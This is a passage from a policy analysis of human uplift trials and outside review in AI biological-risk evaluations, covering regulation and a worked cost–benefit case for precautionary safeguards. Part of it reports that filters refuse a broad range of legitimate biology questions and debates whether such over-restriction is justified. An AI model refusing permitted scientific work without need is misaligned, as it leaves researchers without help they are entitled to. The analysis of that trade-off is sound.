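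The reviewers also found no sign that Anthropic had asked an independent organisation to check its conclusion about chemical and biological risk, although it had given outsiders a near-final version of the model to review other risks. They recommend that Anthropic let an assessor see the private data behind its decision and ask follow-up questions. Outsiders did help produce some of the evidence, as the firm Frontier Design Group worked with Anthropic on the crop-disease exercise and independent experts graded the results, but that is different from checking the conclusion Anthropic drew from all its exercises.

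More experts would make the ratings more stable but would not provide a control group. An outside review also lacks one, but it needs no participants and could probably be finished before a release. The reviewers worry that even expert ratings will become impractical as models improve faster. They found no new automated tests for CB-2 introduced since May 2026 and want Anthropic to develop some.

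### How many developers run trials

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute credited one of seven developers with a human uplift trial. A year later, it looked at the current flagship models of nine developers, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found no such trial reported for any of these models.

The drop from one to none does not mean that developers have stopped running trials. The newer count covers one model per company and evidence up to 3 June 2026. It leaves out Anthropic's trial of Mythos Preview, which was not on general release, and the trials for Mythos 5, which came out later. The institute does mention an earlier Anthropic trial of Opus 4.6. It also credits Google with an earlier trial, but Active Site ran that trial, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google cited preliminary results from it in the risk report for Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model that participants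 had not used.

The count also excludes some research with people. Elsewhere in the index, the institute describes a study in which Google measured how far Gemini 3.1 Pro could manipulate people's beliefs, compared with a control condition without AI. The highest odds ratio was 3.6, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro and below Google's alert threshold. Google could repeat this study for a new model far more easily than a laboratory trial, because a conversation takes much less time than learning to grow cells.

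Independent review is just as rare. The institute looked for any mention of developers commissioning outside experts to verify their dangerous-capability tests and their interpretation of the results, and found none for any of the nine flagships. MCNAIR's second criticism therefore also applies to other developers.

### What the law requires

None of the main rules for advanced AI models requires a human trial. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI commits signatories to evaluations that are at least state of the art. It lists human uplift studies among its example methods, along with benchmarks, red-teaming and simulations. Signatories must also aim for external validity. A regulator could argue that this sometimes calls for human participants, but the code lets signatories choose the method.

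California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a report before or when they release a new frontier model. The report must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. The Future of Life Institute lists New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as sources of the same requirement. These laws make developers report the evaluations they carried out under their own safety frameworks, so a developer that ran only benchmarks could comply by summarising them.

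| Rule | Does it require a human trial? | What developers must do |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | No, it gives uplift studies as an example | Run state-of-the-art evaluations, if they sign |
| California's SB 53 | No | Publish summaries of risk assessments and results |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | Publish summaries of risk assessments and results |
| Illinois's SB 315 | No | Publish summaries and, from 2028, hire an outside auditor every year |

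The Illinois audit could indirectly make trials more common. Auditors will check whether a developer has followed its own framework and will see unredacted documents, so they could discover that a company had skipped a trial it had promised. But this gives companies a reason not to promise trials.

If a law required a human trial before every release, developers would either delay each model by months or satisfy the law with quick written trials too small to show much. Requiring developers to take part in shared trials at regular intervals would fit Righetti's proposal better, but it would still not cover open-weight models adequately.

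### Precaution or proof?

Supporters of early action argue that developers should not need proof of danger before they add safeguards. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works on nuclear and biological security, takes this view in *Risky Business*, which praises OpenAI for classing ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence. Righetti agrees that safeguards should come first, partly because recent filters probably took teams of engineers months to build, so a company that waited for an alarming trial result would have none ready. Early use also gives developers time to find and fix cases where the filters block legitimate questions.

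The opposing view is that benchmarks are too weak a basis for restricting useful science. Active Site's weak result supports this to some extent, and several people lowered their estimates of the risk because of it. Restrictions also inconvenience ordinary users. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi complains that Fable 5 hands users over to the weaker Opus 4.8 for a "(sometimes comically) broad range" of biology questions. Anthropic admitted in 2025 that its filters might sometimes block legitimate questions.

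Whether precaution is worthwhile depends on how likely the danger is and how much the safeguards would harm science. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model doubles a novice's chance of success, and that otherwise it makes no difference. Suppose also that safeguards would prevent 20 units of harm a month if the model were dangerous, and would do 1 unit of harm a month to science in either case. The safeguards are worthwhile as long as the chance of danger is above 5% (1 ÷ 20), so they are worthwhile here.

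A trial that finds no significant effect lowers the chance of danger, but by how much depends on the trial's power:

- Power of 36%, as in Active Site's trial: (0.2 × 0.64) ÷ (0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 14%
- Power of 90%: (0.2 × 0.10) ÷ (0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 2.6%

The safeguards would still be worthwhile after a reassuring result from the smaller trial, so that result should not change the decision. Only the larger trial could justify removing them. People who want human evidence before they accept restrictions therefore need to ask for trials several times larger than Active Site's. But if safeguards set science back by 4 units a month instead of 1, the cut-off would be 20%, and even the smaller trial would be enough to change the decision.

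How much safeguards hinder legitimate work depends heavily on how much they block. Anthropic's 2025 protections targeted long, detailed help with making weapons and did not aim to block single facts that anyone could look up. With Mythos 5 and 5.1, Anthropic also restricted some biological research with both peaceful and harmful uses, even though it had concluded that neither model crossed CB-2. The case for precaution is strong for the narrow filters, which hinder most scientists little, but weaker for the broader restrictions, so Anthropic should have better evidence for keeping those.

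Developers can reduce the cost by giving approved researchers fuller access. NTI asks how companies will vet these researchers, and recent experience suggests this will be difficult. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that Anthropic disrupted five cases between December and August in which people used its models in ways that could have supported biological weapons development. In two of them, researchers wanted help with experiments to enhance dangerous viruses. Anthropic found it hard to judge their intentions and did not regard the cases as evidence of an imminent threat. An uplift trial could estimate how much a model would help such researchers, but it could not identify which of them meant harm.

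Precaution can also remove the incentive to collect better evidence. Anthropic said in 2025 that it might relax the protections on Opus 4 if it concluded the model was below the threshold. But in its 2026 card, it said it may spend less time determining whether a model has crossed a threshold once the relevant safeguards are in place. Precautionary restrictions could then become permanent because nobody has checked whether they are necessary. Righetti urges companies to consider in advance which trial results would require stronger safeguards. Companies could also state which results would lead them to relax safeguards, and set a date for running the trial.
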